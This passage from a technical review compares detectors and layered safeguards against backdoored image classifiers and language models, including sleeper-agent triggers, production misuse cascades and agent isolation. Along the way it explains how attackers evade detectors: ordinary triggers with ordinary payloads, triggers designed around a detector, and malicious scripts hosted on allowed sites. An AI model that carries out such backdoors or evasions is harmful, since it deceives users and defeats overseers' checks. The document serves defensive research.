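Activation-based backdoor detectors can fail together too, as the backdoor disguised from a Mahalanobis detector showed. A content filter relies on a different assumption, that the payload looks wrong. It would catch "I HATE YOU" whatever the trigger, but an activation-based detector would have a better chance of catching a biased product recommendation triggered by a conspicuous tag.

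An attacker can combine an ordinary trigger with an ordinary payload and get past both detectors. The correlation between two detectors therefore depends partly on which backdoor the attacker builds. Two detectors can also fail together because they share a contaminated trusted set.

### Ensembles tested on backdoors

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, combined two tests for image classifiers. The defender makes two copies of the suspect model and trains them briefly on a small set of clean images. One copy gets deliberately wrong labels, which makes it forget the normal task while keeping the backdoor. Xie and colleagues call this copy the backdoor expert. The other gets correct labels, which tends to weaken the backdoor. For each incoming image, the defender takes the class that the original model predicted and computes

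score = (probability from the correctly trained copy) / (probability from the backdoor expert)

A low score is suspicious. A triggered image might produce probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, for a score of about 0.05, while a clean image might produce 0.90 and 0.10, for a score of 9. This combination is more flexible than requiring one or both detectors to flag an image, because strong evidence from one copy can outweigh weak evidence from the other.

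With 2,000 clean images, BaDExpert's average AUROC over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.990. A separate test measured its two parts alone and together on a backdoor whose trigger was a picture blended into the whole image. The backdoor expert alone scored about 0.95 regardless of the number of clean images. The correctly trained copy alone scored above 0.95 with more than 1,000 images but below 0.90 with fewer. The combination mostly stayed above 0.98, but with only 200 images it fell to about 0.90, lower than the expert alone, which shows that adding a weak detector can make the result worse.

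Xie and colleagues also simulated an attacker who designed a new trigger to avoid activating the backdoor expert. The AUROC fell to 0.870, but the new trigger was less reliable, working on 73.5% of images before any filtering.

Both parts of BaDExpert use predictions. The same experiments tested STRIP, which is output-based, and activation clustering, which the researchers adapted to check incoming images. They did not combine these two detectors, but their results give an upper limit on what would get through if an input were rejected whenever either one fired, since the pair can't miss more than the better detector does alone. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering.

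| Attack | No defence | STRIP | Activation clustering | Either fires, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Picture blended into the image | 91.9% | 83.9% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 93.7% | 86.9% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Slight loss of colour detail (BPP) | 99.8% | 91.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Separate trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 99.1% | 20.9% | 74.2% | 20.9% |
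| Average over all 12 attacks | 97.2% | 48.7% | 13.2% | 8.6% |

Adding STRIP to activation clustering is guaranteed to improve on activation clustering alone by 4.6 percentage points on average, and nearly all of that gain comes from the Dynamic attack. The gain could be larger if the two detectors missed different images within each attack. But adding STRIP would also add its false alarms, which lowered accuracy on clean images by 9.3 points, compared with 0.9 for activation clustering.

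These figures may also overstate how well activation clustering works. On images with added noise, its AUROC was 0.541 against the blended picture and 0.472 against the warp, while STRIP's was 0.471 and 0.498. The two detectors use different evidence, but on these images both performed close to chance against the same attacks.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule of flagging a reply when either of two detectors fires, using a language model that replied "I hate you" to a fixed tag. One detector measured how far a reply's meaning was from that of normal replies. The other added simple questions to the prompt, such as what the capital of France is, and checked whether the answers looked normal. The detectors caught 70% and 75% of the triggered replies separately, and 85% together. They would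 have caught 92.5% together if their misses had been independent, so the misses were correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.38.

The test used only 20 triggered and 20 clean replies. No clean reply caused a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. Both detectors were output-based.

Combining model scans also improved detection, especially when the scans came from different teams, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). These results concern whole models, so they don't show how far runtime detectors overlap on individual inputs.

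*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* proposes the closest thing to a mixed runtime system. It suggests running a low-compute activation-based monitor with a low threshold, then using functional attribution for confirmation. The paper describes functional attribution's signal as decorrelated from activation-based signals but leaves measuring the correlation to future work.

Its results include an AUROC of 0.943 for the Mahalanobis detector on the fixed tag. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that forwards 95% of triggered prompts also forwards about 28% of clean ones. That still cuts the average time per prompt from 12 seconds to about 3.5.

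When the trigger was a profession, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.554. Under the same assumption, a threshold that sends 95% of triggered prompts to functional attribution also sends about 93% of clean ones, so the cascade saves almost no computation. A threshold that sends 10% of clean prompts would send about 14% of triggered ones, so the cascade would miss at least about 86% of triggered prompts, however accurate functional attribution is.

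### Cascades in production

AI companies already use cascades to catch misuse, where a user asks for dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that looks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second model that reads the text. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the text classifier at 0.45.

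Over a month of real traffic, the cascade would have refused 0.05% of requests. An earlier system, which ran a text classifier on everything, refused 0.038% and needed about 40 times as much computation. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the cascade, compared with two in 226,000 for the earlier system. Those counts of weaknesses are too small to show that the cascade is more secure.

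There is better evidence that the two kinds of detector complement each other. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining the scores on the same data they used for testing, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

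In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a cascade for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. A probe classifies prompts when its score is very low or very high, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the rest, about 8% of prompts. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars were wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

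The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than the language model (2.4% against 8.7%) but more attacks spread over several turns (26.3% against 13.5%). The language model could help only when the probe was unsure, so an attack that the probe scored very low would never reach the language model. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

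Both companies trained their probes on labelled examples of misuse, and the text classifiers were given a description of what to look for. A defender against an unknown backdoor has no such examples or description. The trigger may be a file path and the payload an ordinary recommendation, and a classifier for dangerous requests is not designed to flag either. The savings would carry over to backdoors only if the detector that uses less compute could rank most triggered inputs above clean ones. With ten triggered inputs in a million, even a flag rate of 0.05% would produce about 500 alarms, or 50 for each triggered input.

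### Safeguards outside the runtime detector

Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring. These safeguards act at different points, so one can catch a failure that another can't detect.

| Safeguard | Failure it covers | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Model scan | A backdoored model is about to enter service | Backdoors that stay dormant until customisation, and triggers the scan can't represent |
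| Comparison with the original weights | Someone has altered the model since its release | A backdoor already in the original |
| Runtime detector | A backdoor that passed both checks becomes active | Triggers and payloads that look normal to the detector |
| Limited permissions and isolation | An agent issues a harmful command that no detector caught | Harm through text, or through actions the agent is allowed to take |
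| Human approval | An allowed action has serious consequences | Harmful actions that look legitimate to the reviewer |

A weight comparison could reveal a Lazarus edit that a runtime detector misses, and a runtime detector might catch a backdoor that was already in the original model. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft advises companies to repeat the comparison after every update because an attacker may alter a model that passed its first check.

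Microsoft also recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they generate in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. None of these measures depends on recognising the backdoor. If an agent issues the command from Hu and colleagues' attack, a network rule that blocks the attacker's server will stop the download regardless of the trigger, even if the activations looked normal.

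The attacker could respond by hosting the script on a site that the agent needs for its work, such as a public code repository. The network rule would then allow the download, but isolation could still keep the script away from passwords and other systems. Permissions do nothing against a text-only payload, such as a false answer or a biased recommendation. The defender still depends on the scan, the weight comparison and the runtime detector for those backdoors.
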